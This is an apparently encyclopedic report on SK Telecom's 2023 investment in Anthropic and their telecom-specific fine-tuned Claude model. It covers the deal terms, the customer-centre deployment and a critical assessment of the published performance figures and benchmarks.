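# SK Telecom and Anthropic's multilingual language model for telecom operators

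## What SK Telecom and Anthropic agreed in August 2023

In August 2023 SK Telecom (SKT), South Korea's largest mobile operator, invested $100 million in Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, and the two agreed to adapt Claude into a multilingual model for telecom operators. SKT later built a Korean customer-service version and used it in its own customer centre. SKT and four foreign operators planned a joint venture to develop a shared multilingual model, but the venture put off building it. The companies have disclosed little about the rest of the project.

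### The companies and the alliance

SKT started in 1984 with car phones. Ryu Young-sang, who became chief executive in November 2021, set out to turn the operator into an AI company. By the summer of 2023, SKT had its own Korean-language model, a consumer assistant called A. (pronounced "A dot"), and many potential users. Its annual report for 2023 lists 15.67 million subscribers on its 5G network alone (SK Telecom, 2024).

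Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and by August 2023 it had raised about $1.5 billion, according to TelecomTV's *SK Telecom to develop telco-optimised LLM with AI partner Anthropic*.

On 27 July 2023, seventeen days before announcing the Anthropic deal, SKT launched the Global Telco AI Alliance (GTAA) in Seoul with Deutsche Telekom of Germany, e& of the United Arab Emirates and Singtel of Singapore. Their common project was the Telco AI Platform, on which each member could build digital assistants and other AI services for its own market. The Asia Business Daily's *Global Telecom Giants Form Elite Alliance* reported at the launch that the members would develop language models together and adapt them locally instead of each paying for a large platform.

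The four companies had so far signed only a memorandum of understanding. A working group would discuss co-investment and joint development before they reached any definitive agreement, according to Fulde's *SK Telecom, Deutsche Telekom, e& and Singtel form Global Telco AI Alliance*. In the same announcement, Claudia Nemat, Deutsche Telekom's board member for technology, praised the alliance's "open-vendor approach", which would let members pick the best technology for each application. This wording did not bind the other three operators to Claude.

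### Three terms and a roaming plan

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. It generates an answer one piece at a time, using billions of numbers called weights to calculate which piece is likely to come next. Suppose a customer asks whether her roaming plan covers calls home from Madrid. A general model can produce a fluent reply, but its training text probably contained little about her operator's current tariffs, so the reply may describe another company's plan or one that does not exist.

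Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples from one field or task, which changes its weights. Here the examples might be past roaming questions paired with answers that experienced staff approve. After enough examples, the model tends to use the operator's product names and include the step customers usually forget, such as switching the plan on before departure. It can get prices wrong, because the prices it learned in training go out of date as soon as the operator changes them.

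In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches the operator's documents for passages about the roaming plan and gives them to the model with the question. The model composes its answer from those passages, and its weights don't change. When staff correct the document, the next answer can reflect the correction. But if the search returns the wrong tariff page, the model has the wrong material to work from.

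One system can use both fine-tuning and RAG, but the August 2023 announcements mention only fine-tuning. SKT used RAG in its later work on Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *SK Telecom improves telco-specific Q&A by fine-tuning Anthropic's Claude models* describes that work.

### The terms

SKT announced the deal on 13 August, and Anthropic published its own post two days later. In its English release, *SKT Invests USD 100 Million in Anthropic and Joins Forces*, republished by TelecomTV, SKT listed four uses for the customized Claude: marketing, sales, industry-specific customer service, and interactive consumer applications. SKT wrote that operators would get better performance than from more general models, but it gave no figure and named no model or test for the comparison.

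Anthropic's *SKT Partnership Announcement* (2023) explains the method more fully. SKT's experts would give feedback on Claude's responses, and that feedback would be used in further training. In the roaming case, Claude might draft a reply, an SKT specialist might mark it down for leaving out the activation step, and that judgement would become training material for the next version. Anthropic argued that a model trained this way could apply the skill of a few specialists to far more conversations than they could handle themselves. The post does not specify whether the experts would score answers, choose between two of them or rewrite them.

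Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, would oversee the direction of the customization and the product roadmap. Putting a founder in charge suggests that Anthropic took the project seriously, at least when it signed the agreement.

SK Telecom's Korean release, *SKT, 美 앤트로픽에 1억 달러 투자* (2023) ("SKT invests $100 million in US company Anthropic"), has details that the English one lacks. SKT wrote that Anthropic would supply it with tools for fine-tuning and optimizing a base model for particular purposes. This leaves some doubt about who would do the training. Anthropic described training Claude itself while SKT contributed expertise, but an operator with its own tools could do part of the training. The two arrangements are compatible, and the companies may well have intended both.

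It is also slightly unclear which model the companies started from. Anthropic described the product as a custom version of Claude. According to a subheading in the Korean release, the joint model would build on SKT's Korean-language LLM, and Ryu spoke of combining that LLM with Anthropic's capabilities. Neither company explained what this would involve. SKT might have contributed Korean training data, experience, or a second model to run beside Claude. Anthropic's description is the safest to rely on, since it was describing its own product.

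SKT and Anthropic agreed to bring the model to the Telco AI Platform. Alliance members could then move straight to services for their own customers without building their own LLMs, which SKT called costly and slow. SKT described the platform as "currently being built", but under the July memorandum the four operators had yet to decide how to develop it or who would pay.

### Money, resale and motives

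The $100 million (about 130 billion won) bought SKT a minority stake of about 2 percent, according to DigitalToday. SKT's Silicon Valley venture arm, SK Telecom Venture Capital, had already invested in Anthropic in the $450 million funding round of May 2023. Jander (2023) noted in *SK Telecom Invests $100 Million in Anthropic* that SKT would not disclose how much it had invested in that round. When Anthropic announced the round, it listed five investors "and others" but did not name SKT.

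SKT has since invested more. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO*, put its total investment at around $200 million and the value of its shares at about $3.75 billion, close to nineteen times as much, at the close of Anthropic's first day of trading in November 2026. The gain reflects the value of Anthropic as a whole, and SKT would have made it even if nobody had fine-tuned Claude for telecom. SKT is now considering selling shares.

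SKT also described, in Korean, a sales arrangement that its English release left out. As Anthropic's official "premier partner", SKT would offer Claude and the jointly developed model to companies in Korea, and it expected to win customers on price. Anthropic's post calls SKT a commercial partner but doesn't mention resale. By its own account, SKT carried out at least part of this plan in January 2024, when it opened an Enterprise AI Market where Korean companies and public bodies could choose among several LLMs, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

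SKT already had its own model, but it wanted a partner partly because building a leading LLM takes a great deal of capital and time, and partly to gain bargaining power. On an earnings call a few days before the deal, Jeong Seok-geun, SKT's head of global AI technology business, told analysts that big technology companies dominated LLMs and that telecom operators were struggling to secure the technology. He argued that by acting together, operators could gain economies of scale and negotiate from a stronger position. Light Reading's *New telco AI group aiming for global leadership, says SKT* also reports that Jeong warned against repeating earlier technology shifts, in which the industry gave up strategic businesses to rivals. The deal was in some tension with that aim because it made the alliance's platform depend on an outside developer, though a stake in the developer may have eased this.

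SKT gave Anthropic's safety work as another reason. It told Baek, in *SK Telecom invests $100. mil in US AI startup Anthropic*, that Anthropic had a "strong safety record" thanks to Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to criticize and revise its own answers against a written list of principles. SKT also noted that President Joe Biden had invited Anthropic's chief executive to the White House in May 2023 to discuss AI security and safety. The invitation is weak evidence of a safety record, because the chief executives of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were invited too. Still, operators have a practical reason to care about safety, since a model that talks to millions of subscribers can give harmful or false answers in the operator's name. SKT and Anthropic published no safety requirement for the telecom model.

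*SKT invests $100m in AI firm Anthropic* (Mun, 2023) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company chose SKT for its experience in building a Korean LLM and its knowledge of the telecom business. Amodei also expected industry-specific models to make deployments safer and more reliable. The deal gave Anthropic $100 million, a sales channel in Korea and a possible route to three more large operators.

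It was less clear whether those operators would want the model. In Futurum Group's *Global Telco AI Alliance and SK Telecom's Anthropic Investment*, an analyst found it hard to imagine that SKT's money would not strongly influence the alliance's model, and wondered how the other members would react. The analyst added that the largest operators compete hard, hold a lot of proprietary data, and in some cases had probably already considered building models with Anthropic or its competitors. Rogers (2023), in *Generative AI Watch*, said more mildly that SKT would have to coordinate more closely with its allies to keep the work in line with their needs. Both analysts wrote within weeks of the announcement and had only public statements to go on. Still, they had found a real gap, since the benefits of SKT and Anthropic's agreement depended partly on companies that were not party to it.

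### Two versions of the release

SKT's English release exists in two versions, which differ in the languages they list and in their coverage of the alliance. In the copy at TelecomTV, the planned model supports languages "including" Korean, English, German, Japanese, Arabic and Spanish, and three paragraphs cover the alliance and its platform. The copy now on SKT's website, SK Telecom's *SKT Invests USD 100 Million in Anthropic and Joins Forces* (2023), lists only Korean, English, Japanese and Spanish and omits those three paragraphs. The alliance still appears there in an introductory line and in Ryu's remark about "global telco partners".

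The four-language wording dates back to at least August 2023, well before SKT last modified that web page on 14 June 2024. Anthropic listed the same four languages, followed by "and more", on 15 August 2023, and Chowdhry (2023), in *Anthropic*, printed them three days later in sentences very close to SKT's. Tomás (2023), in *SK Telecom invests $100m in Anthropic to boost AI innovation*, still included all six languages and the platform on 15 August. Both wordings were therefore in use within a week of the announcement.

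| Text | Date | Languages | Alliance members' use of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom, Korean release | 13 August 2023 | Six | In a subheading only |
| SK Telecom, English release, copy at TelecomTV | No date on the copy | Six | Yes |
| Tomás | 15 August 2023 | Six | Yes |
| Anthropic | 15 August 2023 | Four "and more" | No |
| Chowdhry | 18 August 2023 | Four | No |
| SK Telecom, English release, copy on SKT's site | 13 August 2023, modified 14 June 2024 | Four | No |

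A subheading in the Korean release says that Deutsche Telekom, e& and Singtel will be able to develop customized services on the platform, but no paragraph in the body discusses this. The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Invests 100 Billion KRW in US Anthropic to Strengthen AI Competitiveness* does include such a paragraph, which matches German to Deutsche Telekom, Arabic to e& and English to Singtel.

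The shorter version lacks German and Arabic, each the language of an alliance member. Neither SKT nor Anthropic has given a reason for the change. The other operators may have objected, or SKT may have spoken for them too soon, but a routine correction would look the same. Both versions use the word "including" in their lists of languages, so the shorter one does not rule out German or Arabic. However, SKT dropped its explicit commitments to include those two languages and to deliver the model to the alliance.

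### What the later record can be checked against

Every version of the announcement lists at least Korean, English, Japanese and Spanish, so a model that works only in Korean would not meet that minimum. Only the longer version adds German and Arabic. Both versions of the English release and Anthropic's post list the same uses: customer service, marketing, sales and consumer applications. The Korean release has no such list. A call-centre tool would cover customer service.

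The announcements differ on who would receive the model. SKT is a recipient under any reading, and the Korean release adds companies that would buy the model through SKT. The longer English version includes the alliance's members. Anthropic wrote more loosely that the technology would serve operators "around the world". The alliance's members later signed a joint venture agreement of their own to develop multilingual models for telecom companies, as Deutsche Telekom (2024) announced.

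None of the releases gives a delivery date, so nobody can say that the model was late. They also omit the price for operators, the model's size and the version of Claude that Anthropic would start from. They don't specify who would own the fine-tuned model, which would be built from Anthropic's Claude with feedback from SKT's experts. Ownership would affect whether SKT could have passed the model on to Deutsche Telekom, e& or Singtel without Anthropic's consent.

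## The model SK Telecom put into its customer centre

### One planned model becomes several

On 23 August 2023, ten days after announcing the Anthropic deal, SKT set out a "multi-LLM" strategy for selling AI to companies and public bodies. It would offer its own model, Anthropic's and one from the Korean company Konan, and match each to suitable work. According to The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Advances Multi-LLM... Targeting Generative AI Market for Enterprise and Public Use*, SKT considered its own model best for conversation and valued Konan's for its Korean-language data. It considered Claude well suited to giving answers that follow ethical principles and to handling long documents, since Claude could take in about 75,000 words at once.

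By April 2024 SKT had extended this approach to the telecom model. Anthropic had described one multilingual model, a custom version of Claude. At a press briefing in Seoul on 30 April, SKT presented its "Telco LLM" as a group of models built on three bases: its own A.X, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Claude.

The Korean release for the briefing, SK Telecom's *SKT, ‘AI 멀티엔진’ 시동… 韓 ‘텔코LLM’ 6월 출격 예정* (2024), gives two reasons for using several models. Eric Davis, who headed SKT's work with outside AI developers, argued that one general-purpose model could not easily handle everything an operator wants to do. SKT added that the better general models cost more to run and may still lack telecom knowledge. Using several models also made SKT less dependent on any one developer, which fits Jeong's earlier concern about bargaining power.

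SKT wrote that the Claude version had learned ethical principles thoroughly and could recognize new Korean slang, swearing and threats from their context. This would be useful in a call centre, where some callers are abusive, but SKT gave no test results to support the claim.

### How SKT trained the models

SKT described a four-step cycle. In the first step, it gathered data on its services, products, membership benefits and past customer enquiries, then selected and cleaned what it wanted to use. This included structured data, such as a table of tariffs, and unstructured data, such as the text of a conversation.

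SKT then fine-tuned the models on procedures such as moving a phone number from one operator to another, on Korean telecom terms such as the official handset subsidy, and on its internal guidelines, including those on AI ethics.

The third step was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Customer-centre agents scored the model's answers for usefulness and understanding of context. A diagram in the release shows two "reward models" at this stage. A reward model learns to predict how good an answer is, so that training can cover far more answers than agents have time to score. Training then adjusts the LLM's weights to make answers with high predicted scores more likely. One of SK Telecom's reward models scored helpfulness and learned from human feedback, while the other scored safety and relied on Anthropic's Constitutional AI. SK Telecom did not specify whether all three versions were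 trained with both.

This step closely resembles Anthropic's plan of August 2023. It also settles a detail that Anthropic had left open, since the agents scored answers.

Finally, SKT tested the models on language, reasoning and telecom tasks. If a model did badly at a task, such as distinguishing a question about a plan from a request to change an add-on service, SKT would collect more examples of that kind and fine-tune again. Lee reported in *SK Telecom set to complete Korean language LLM in June* that outside clients interested in adapting the models would carry out these final tests. SKT's release doesn't mention them.

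### From briefing to call centre

SKT expected to finish development in June 2024. Lee reported that the Korean version would come first and global versions later, but SKT gave no date for those. Jung Min-young, who ran SKT's AI platform, said the model needed testing before internal use and would probably reach the customer centre within the year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SKT to Launch Telco LLM in June*.

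The first report of its use came earlier, on 10 July 2024, when Anthropic's product announcement *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* included a statement from Davis. He said SKT had embedded a fine-tuned Claude in its customer support operations, where it was producing summaries, topics and action items from call logs. SKT's own chronology starts three months later, with a month-long beta test that began in mid-October. On 18 November the company announced that the test was complete and that the tool for summarizing calls would arrive in December. Davis may have been describing an earlier, smaller trial, in which case the results he gave in July did not come from the system SKT later rolled out.

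SKT had spent a year preparing for the beta. It reorganized its internal knowledge base so that AI could search it, and dozens of customer-service experts helped create training data. The search assistant went live on 21 October. Two days later SKT added a tool that sorts the photos, scans and faxes customers send. The tool uses a separate model that reads images as well as text. SKT wrote that agents liked the search assistant, especially because it reduced the workload of newer staff. The English release refers only to "leading global LLM companies", but The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Successfully Operates AI Customer Center Beta Service* names Anthropic as one of the partners.

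In March 2025, nineteen months after the deal, SKT confirmed that its customer centre was using the version built on Claude. Davis had discussed it two days earlier at Anthropic's first official event in Korea, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Innovates Customer Support with Telco LLM Based on Generative AI 'Claude'*.

Davis explained the choice of Claude in an Anthropic customer case study, *SK Telecom enhances customer support for millions of Koreans with Claude*. SKT evaluated several LLMs. It cared most about avoiding answers that would damage its brand, and Anthropic's focus on safety appealed to it. Davis also found Claude "more relatable and creative" than the alternatives. SKT worked hard to get Claude to respond fast enough on Amazon Bedrock. The case study contains no scores for the models SKT turned down.

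### What happens during a call

Suppose a customer has renewed her bank card and has to set up automatic payment again. She speaks to a human agent, who types a question in ordinary language. The system uses RAG to suggest an answer from SKT's documents, and the agent decides what to tell the customer. Previously, the agent had to find the right page, read it and summarise it while the customer waited.

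When the call ends, the model summarises it, identifies its topics and sentiment, and writes a to-do list. *TelBench* (Lee, Arya and colleagues, 2024), a test published by SKT's researchers, covers these four tasks, among others, and shows what SKT wanted from each. It includes 500 examples each for summaries, topics and sentiment, and 100 for to-do lists.

- The summary should concentrate on what the customer wanted and what the agent did about it, so that the next agent can catch up quickly.
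- The topic should be specific. For a call about roaming in Thailand, "Baro 3GB Plan" is a good topic and "travel" is a poor one.
- The to-do list should contain whatever the agent promised. In one sample call an agent offers to text a customer the steps for cancelling a phone app, so sending that text goes on the list. Many calls need no follow-up, and the model has to recognize those as well.
- Sentiment is positive, negative or neutral. A "thank you" at the end of a call is usually just politeness, and the model shouldn't count it as satisfaction.

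People still oversee the results, according to Anthropic, which doesn't specify whether an agent reads every write-up or only some of them.

In April 2024 SKT said an average call took about three minutes, plus 30 seconds or more for the write-up. On those numbers, removing the write-up entirely would save about a seventh of the agent's time, enough to take roughly 17 percent more calls. The real saving would be smaller, because agents also need time to check the model's version. The November 2024 announcement is inconsistent about how long the write-up takes. The Asia Business Daily quoted SKT as saying about 30 seconds on average, while SKT called it "minutes-long" in English. The 30-second figure is probably the better one, because it appears in both the April and the November material.

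### What the published figures measure

SKT and Anthropic have published five figures on how well the system works.

| Figure | What it measures | Comparison | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% increase | Positive feedback on "our agents' responses" | Unclear | Anthropic, July 2024 |
| 37% improvement | Unnamed performance indicators for telecom tasks | Unclear | Anthropic, July 2024 |
| 34% increase | Agents' ratings of the AI's answers during calls | SKT's previous services | The Asia Business Daily, March 2025 |
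| 68% decrease | Share of low-quality answers | Claude before fine-tuning | Anthropic, case study |
| About 89% | Quality of the write-up after a call | Human agents' quality | Anthropic, case study |

The two figures from 2024 are the hardest to interpret. "Our agents' responses" could mean what staff told customers or what Claude suggested to staff, and the feedback could have come from staff or customers.

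The 34 percent figure is easier to check. Anthropic reports that agents' ratings rose from 3.3 to the "mid-4s", and elsewhere that performance rose to "over 4.3". Since 3.3 × 1.34 = 4.4, the percentage is consistent with the scores. Neither company has named the scale. SKT's researchers used a five-point scale for human ratings in TelBench, and if the agents did too, the system would have closed about two-thirds of the gap between 3.3 and a perfect score.

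However, the rise can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone. Anthropic attributes it to the combination of Claude with SKT's in-house retrieval model, which Davis called "a killer combination". SKT had also reorganized the documents that the system searches. A comparison with SKT's previous services measures the combined effect of these changes, and nobody has published how much each one contributed.

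The 68 percent reduction in poor answers is better evidence for fine-tuning, because it compares the tuned model with the same model before tuning, assuming both versions had the same documents to work from. Because the reduction is relative, 25 poor answers in every 100 would fall to 8, but 5 in every 100 would fall to between 1 and 2. The Asia Business Daily describes the same 68 percent as a fall in the customer centre after SKT introduced the model, which is a different comparison.

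The 89 percent means that the model's write-ups were somewhat worse than human agents', not that 89 percent of them were correct. The argument for automating this step therefore depends on the time it saves and on someone catching the worse write-ups.

None of the five figures comes with a sample size, a test period or a control group. SKT could have given the assistant to half its agents and compared them with the other half over the same weeks, to separate the tool's effect from seasonal changes in enquiries or staff gaining experience. There are also no figures for customers, such as how long they waited, whether they had to call again or whether the agent solved their problem. Davis wrote in July 2024 that overall customer satisfaction had "measurably" improved, but gave no figures.

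SKT's call-centre awards don't fill this gap. In May 2026 it won a Korean service-quality award for the fourteenth year in a row, according to Digital Today's *SKT customer service center named excellent call center for 14th straight year* (2026). In September it came top in another index for the fifth year running, according to 전's *SKT, 콜센터품질지수 5년 연속 최우수...AI는 반복업무, 상담사는 공감* (2026). Both runs began before SKT used Claude, so they show that the service was good before then and has remained so.

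SKT could have published firmer evidence. Lee and colleagues tested six general models on TelBench, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. They used GPT-4-Turbo to grade summaries and topics out of five, after checking its grades against human ratings of 100 calls. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on topics, with 3.83 to GPT-4-Turbo's 3.63, and GPT-4-Turbo scored highest on summaries, with 4.35 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 4.05. GPT-4-Turbo's lead on summaries deserves some caution because it was grading its own summaries. The paper appeared in November 2024, when SKT's search assistant was already running, but it has no results for any of SKT's fine-tuned models. Amazon Web Services' AI blog describes a separate experiment that SKT ran with Claude on its technical documents.

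### Which model runs the centre in 2026

By May 2026 SKT was using AI in all its customer centres, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Improved Customer Service Quality with AI* (2026). A chatbot and an automated phone service answer customers around the clock. When they can't resolve a problem, a human agent takes over, assisted by an "AI Real-Time Assistant". AI then classifies the record after the call. These functions are much the same as in 2024, but neither this article nor Digital Today's identifies the model behind them. The Asia Business Daily names ChatGPT and Claude only in its account of KT, a rival of SKT.

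It is therefore unclear whether SKT still uses Claude there or has replaced it with A.X. In the October 2025 interview *With Fast-Evolving AI, Experimentation and Trials Are a Must*, SKT wrote that Anthropic was working closely with it to develop a Telco LLM, which the interview calls "TelClaude". The partnership was evidently still active, but the interview doesn't specify which model the customer centre was using.

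SKT has chosen other models for other products. Microsoft describes how SKT fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models for Korean and telecom tasks on its AI platform. 서 (2026), in *[모두의 AI②] SKT "AI가 대신 전화해 병원·택시 예약⋯실행형 에이전트로 승부* reported that SKT intends to start with Korean models only, including A.X K2, for a government-backed consumer service planned for December 2026. This plan is weak evidence about the customer centre's model, because the government project favours Korean models.

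*TelAgentBench* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025), another paper by SKT researchers, compared 15 general models on Korean telecom tasks. One test measured how closely a model follows the documents it is given, which is most of what the search assistant has to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.860 on this test, and Google's Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, scored 0.868. Claude did much better on reasoning, scoring 0.849 to Gemma's 0.604. SKT might reasonably have switched to a cheaper model for looking up tariffs during a call. The comparison did not include A.X or any of the fine-tuned models.

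Fine-tuning also makes a model harder to keep up to date, because the new weights don't carry over to the next version of Claude. If the version SKT tuned is withdrawn, SKT has to fine-tune a newer one or rely on an untuned model with good document search. SKT was already training its Claude version in April 2024, a month after the Claude 3 models came out, so it probably started from one of those or an older model. Neither Anthropic's July 2024 post nor its case study identifies the version, so it is unclear how the retirement of the Claude 3 models affected the customer centre.

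## What tests of the fine-tuned Claude showed

The most detailed published test of a fine-tuned Claude took place outside the customer centre. SKT worked with Amazon's Generative AI Innovation Center, a team that helps Amazon's cloud customers adapt AI models, to test how well Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle-sized model of the Claude 3 family, could answer Korean questions from SKT's technical documents. Amazon's account of the work, republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub, is undated but probably appeared between 2024 and October 2025. The experiment was part of Amazon's Custom Model Program, which began in 2024 according to Marlowe's *Custom Intelligence*, and SKT's October 2025 interview with Anthropic links to the account.

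### The experiment on SKT's technical documents

The system already used RAG, so Claude received passages from SKT's documents with each question. But the answers didn't have the tone and style SKT wanted, and the search sometimes returned irrelevant documents, which could lead Claude to a wrong answer. SKT and Amazon wanted concise answers that cited the right links and read like a set of reference answers.

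They first rewrote the system prompt, the instructions Claude receives with every question, to include standard rules for formatting answers and citing documents. They then fine-tuned the model and kept the new prompt.

| Version of Claude 3 Sonnet | ROUGE-3 | ROUGE-L | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, no fine-tuning | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| New prompt | +38.3% | +13.4% | +52.9% |
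| New prompt and fine-tuning | +58.1% | +26.8% | +70.6% |
| Fine-tuning's own share (calculated) | +14.3% | +11.8% | +11.5% |

The second and third rows both give changes from the baseline, so the gain from fine-tuning alone has to be calculated. If the baseline ROUGE-3 score is 1, the new prompt raises it to 1.383 and fine-tuning raises it further to 1.581. Fine-tuning therefore adds about 14 percent over the new prompt alone (1.581 / 1.383 = 1.143). The same calculation gives about 12 percent for the other two measures.

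Better instructions therefore improved ROUGE-3 and citations more than fine-tuning did, and ROUGE-L slightly more. This comparison may slightly understate the effect of fine-tuning, because SKT and Amazon published no result for a fine-tuned model with the old prompt, and training alone might have taught Claude some of the same formatting and citation habits. Still, an operator can always write a good prompt first, so it would be paying for only the gain that fine-tuning adds to a good prompt.

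SKT and Amazon published only percentage changes, without the underlying scores or the number of test questions. Citation accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so a 70.6 percent increase means the original model cited correctly at most 58.6 percent of the time. The two citation gains equal 9/17 and 12/17 to the last published digit, which would fit 17 correct citations at the start, 26 with the new prompt and 29 after fine-tuning. Larger numbers in the same proportions would fit too, but if the test was that small, fine-tuning added only three correct citations.

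### What ROUGE measures

ROUGE scores an answer by the wording it shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-3 counts sequences of three consecutive words that appear in both. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, even if other words come in between.

Dividing either count by the total for the reference gives recall (R), and dividing it by the total for the answer gives precision (P). Researchers often combine them as F1 = 2PR / (P + R). SKT and Amazon don't specify which of these three scores they used, but all three are the same in the example below because every sentence has eight words.

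A reference answer of "roaming plan can be cancelled in the app", for example, contains six three-word sequences, from "roaming plan can" to "in the app".

| Answer | Correct? | Shared three-word sequences | ROUGE-3 | Longest shared series | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "roaming plan can be stopped in the app" | Yes | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 7 of 8 words | 0.875 |
| "roaming plan cannot be cancelled in the app" | No | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 7 of 8 words | 0.875 |

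The first answer replaces "cancelled" with a synonym, and the second replaces "can" with "cannot". Each loses the three sequences that contain the replaced word, so their scores are identical, even though only the second would mislead a customer. The same problem occurs in Korean, where "can cancel" and "cannot cancel" often differ only in the last word, *itseumnida* or *eopseumnida*.

ROUGE was still a sensible way to check whether answers resembled the reference answers in style, as SKT wanted, because it measures shared wording. It is a poor measure of whether the answers were true. Citation accuracy is a better one, although a model can link to the right document and still misread it.

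SKT and Amazon also measured embedding similarity, which compares texts by having a model convert each one into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The score rose by a little over 4 percent, far less than either ROUGE score. Texts on the same subject usually start out with high similarity, which leaves less room for improvement, so the 4 percent rise may understate how much Claude improved. But a small rise would also be expected if Claude had mainly learned to put similar content into SKT's preferred words.

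In SKT's own research, models that scored higher on wording did not always score higher on correctness. In TelAgentBench, Lee and colleagues scored the same answers on both, using a Korean version of ROUGE-L for wording and two LLMs to check each statement against the reference. On 50 questions about network hardware, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.558 and 0.560 on correctness, but GPT-4o scored a quarter higher on wording. On customer-service questions, Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 14 percent higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on wording but lower on correctness, with 0.526 against Sonnet's 0.562.

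The earlier TelBench paper has a similar case. Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral-Large had close ROUGE-L scores for call summaries, 0.424 and 0.410, but GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, gave them 3.89 and 2.77 out of five. GPT-4-Turbo ranked summaries much as people did, with a correlation of 0.72, but often gave different marks (Cohen's kappa, which measures exact agreement beyond chance, was only 0.35). Lee and colleagues call automatic scoring "imperfect" but use it because it is cheap enough to repeat after every round of tuning.

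These comparisons are all between different models, so they can't rule out that fine-tuning made Claude's answers more correct. But they show that a 12 or 14 percent gain in shared wording is compatible with no improvement in correctness.

### How many examples fine-tuning needed

Training examples are expensive because they take experts' time, so SKT and Amazon tested whether Claude could write some of them. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet the documents on which the existing examples were based and had it write new questions and answers. They then compared an untuned model with three versions fine-tuned on different sets of examples.

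People ranked the four models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. An answer earned four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for last.

| Training examples | Points out of 160 | Average per ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 real | 114 | 2.85 |
| 500 real and 1,500 synthetic | 112 | 2.80 |
| 500 real | 85 | 2.13 |
| None | 84 | 2.10 |

A maximum of 160 means there were only 40 rankings. (Forty complete rankings would add up to 400 points, but these totals add up to 395, so a few were probably tied or incomplete.) If people had ranked the answers at random, two models would typically have ended up about 12 points apart, so the one-point gap between 500 examples and none is meaningless, as is the two-point gap between the top two. The gap of 27 or more between the top two and the bottom two is probably real, but that would be less certain if several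 people judged the same few questions. SKT and Amazon don't say how many questions there were.

Five hundred real examples alone made no visible difference, so an operator could pay experts to write that many and gain nothing. Adding 1,500 synthetic examples produced a model that people liked about as much as one trained on 2,000 real ones, which is encouraging for operators with little data. Nobody tested synthetic examples alone, so the experiment doesn't show that operators can do without experts. If Claude misreads a document when writing an example, the new model can learn the mistake, and a preference ranking may miss it, especially if the wrong answer is well written.

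It is also unclear which model SKT and Amazon trained in this part of the work. It may not have been Claude 3 Sonnet, because one of their aims was to use a large model's output to improve a smaller, cheaper one.

Other operators could have fine-tuned a smaller Claude model in a similar way, though this wouldn't have given them SKT's model. AWS announced in *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock* that any customer could fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, with between 32 and 10,000 examples, so two thousand would fit easily. AWS also recommended using larger Claude models to write or improve the examples. Each customer would train a private copy and would have to buy dedicated computing capacity to run it.

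### TelClaude and the 58 percent claim

In an interview it published in October 2025, SK Telecom (SKT) asked Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann what made "TelClaude", the telecom model the two companies had developed, valuable to operators. Mann replied that training on SKT's documentation had improved the model's accuracy by 58 percent.

The words "improved by 58%" link to Amazon's account of the experiment, where the only matching figure is a 58.1 percent gain in ROUGE-3. Mann was almost certainly referring to that gain, although the interview doesn't name the measure. If so, his description is wrong in two ways. First, ROUGE-3 measures shared wording, so a false answer can score as well as a true one, as the "cannot be cancelled" example shows. Second, Mann credited the whole gain to training, but the new prompt alone had raised the score by 38.3 percent, and fine-tuning then raised that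 higher score by only 14 percent.

"Improved by 58%" would be hard to interpret even for a true accuracy score, because it could mean a rise from 20 to about 32 percent or from 60 to about 95. An operator would be unlikely to let customers use a model that scored 32 percent. Oddly, Anthropic had a larger number available that was closer to accuracy, the 70.6 percent gain in correct citations.

The Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily made an even larger claim. Its article *Anthropic Co-Founder* (2025) reported that accuracy had "more than doubled" after training on SKT's network data. Doubling would be a gain of 100 percent, which is larger than any of the published gains. The article covered the interview on 23 October, five days before the date on SKT's English version. The newspaper may have misread the figure or worked from a different Korean text.

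Mann's second claim was that other companies "don't need massive amounts of data to get similar results". The claim also links to Amazon's account and presumably refers to the synthetic examples. The ranking test supports a narrower claim, that an operator with 500 real examples and a capable model to write the rest might match the result of 2,000 real ones. SKT and Amazon measured this by people's preferences, using one operator's documents. They published no ROUGE or citation scores for the four versions, so "similar results" can't be assumed to include the 58 percent figure.

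Mann also said that the model supports Korean, English, Japanese and Spanish, the four languages Anthropic had named in August 2023, and that operators could use one system across all their markets. The published results are all for Korean. Amazon's account describes improvements for Korean-language uses, and SKT's researchers list the restriction to Korean as a limitation of TelAgentBench. Claude could already write in all four languages before fine-tuning, so Mann's statement may be true without any telecom training in the other three. An operator in Spain or Japan would need to know whether training on Korean documents improves answers about its own tariffs in its own language, but no public test has measured this.

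SKT was more cautious. In Anthropic's customer case study, Davis said, "We're going to build a way more multilingual, way deeper model", which suggests he considered the multilingual part unfinished. The case study is undated, but Mann's interview links to it, so it was probably online by October 2025.

In the same interview, Mann said that SKT's engineers gave detailed feedback on Claude's responses and that this exposed unusual cases Anthropic would never have met in a lab. This matches the kind of exchange Anthropic promised in 2023. Mann gave no examples, and nobody has published a measure of what the feedback changed.

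### What SKT's own benchmarks add

SKT could have tested TelClaude more directly with TelBench, which includes several tasks with definite right answers. TelBench results for general models also show where telecom training might help most.

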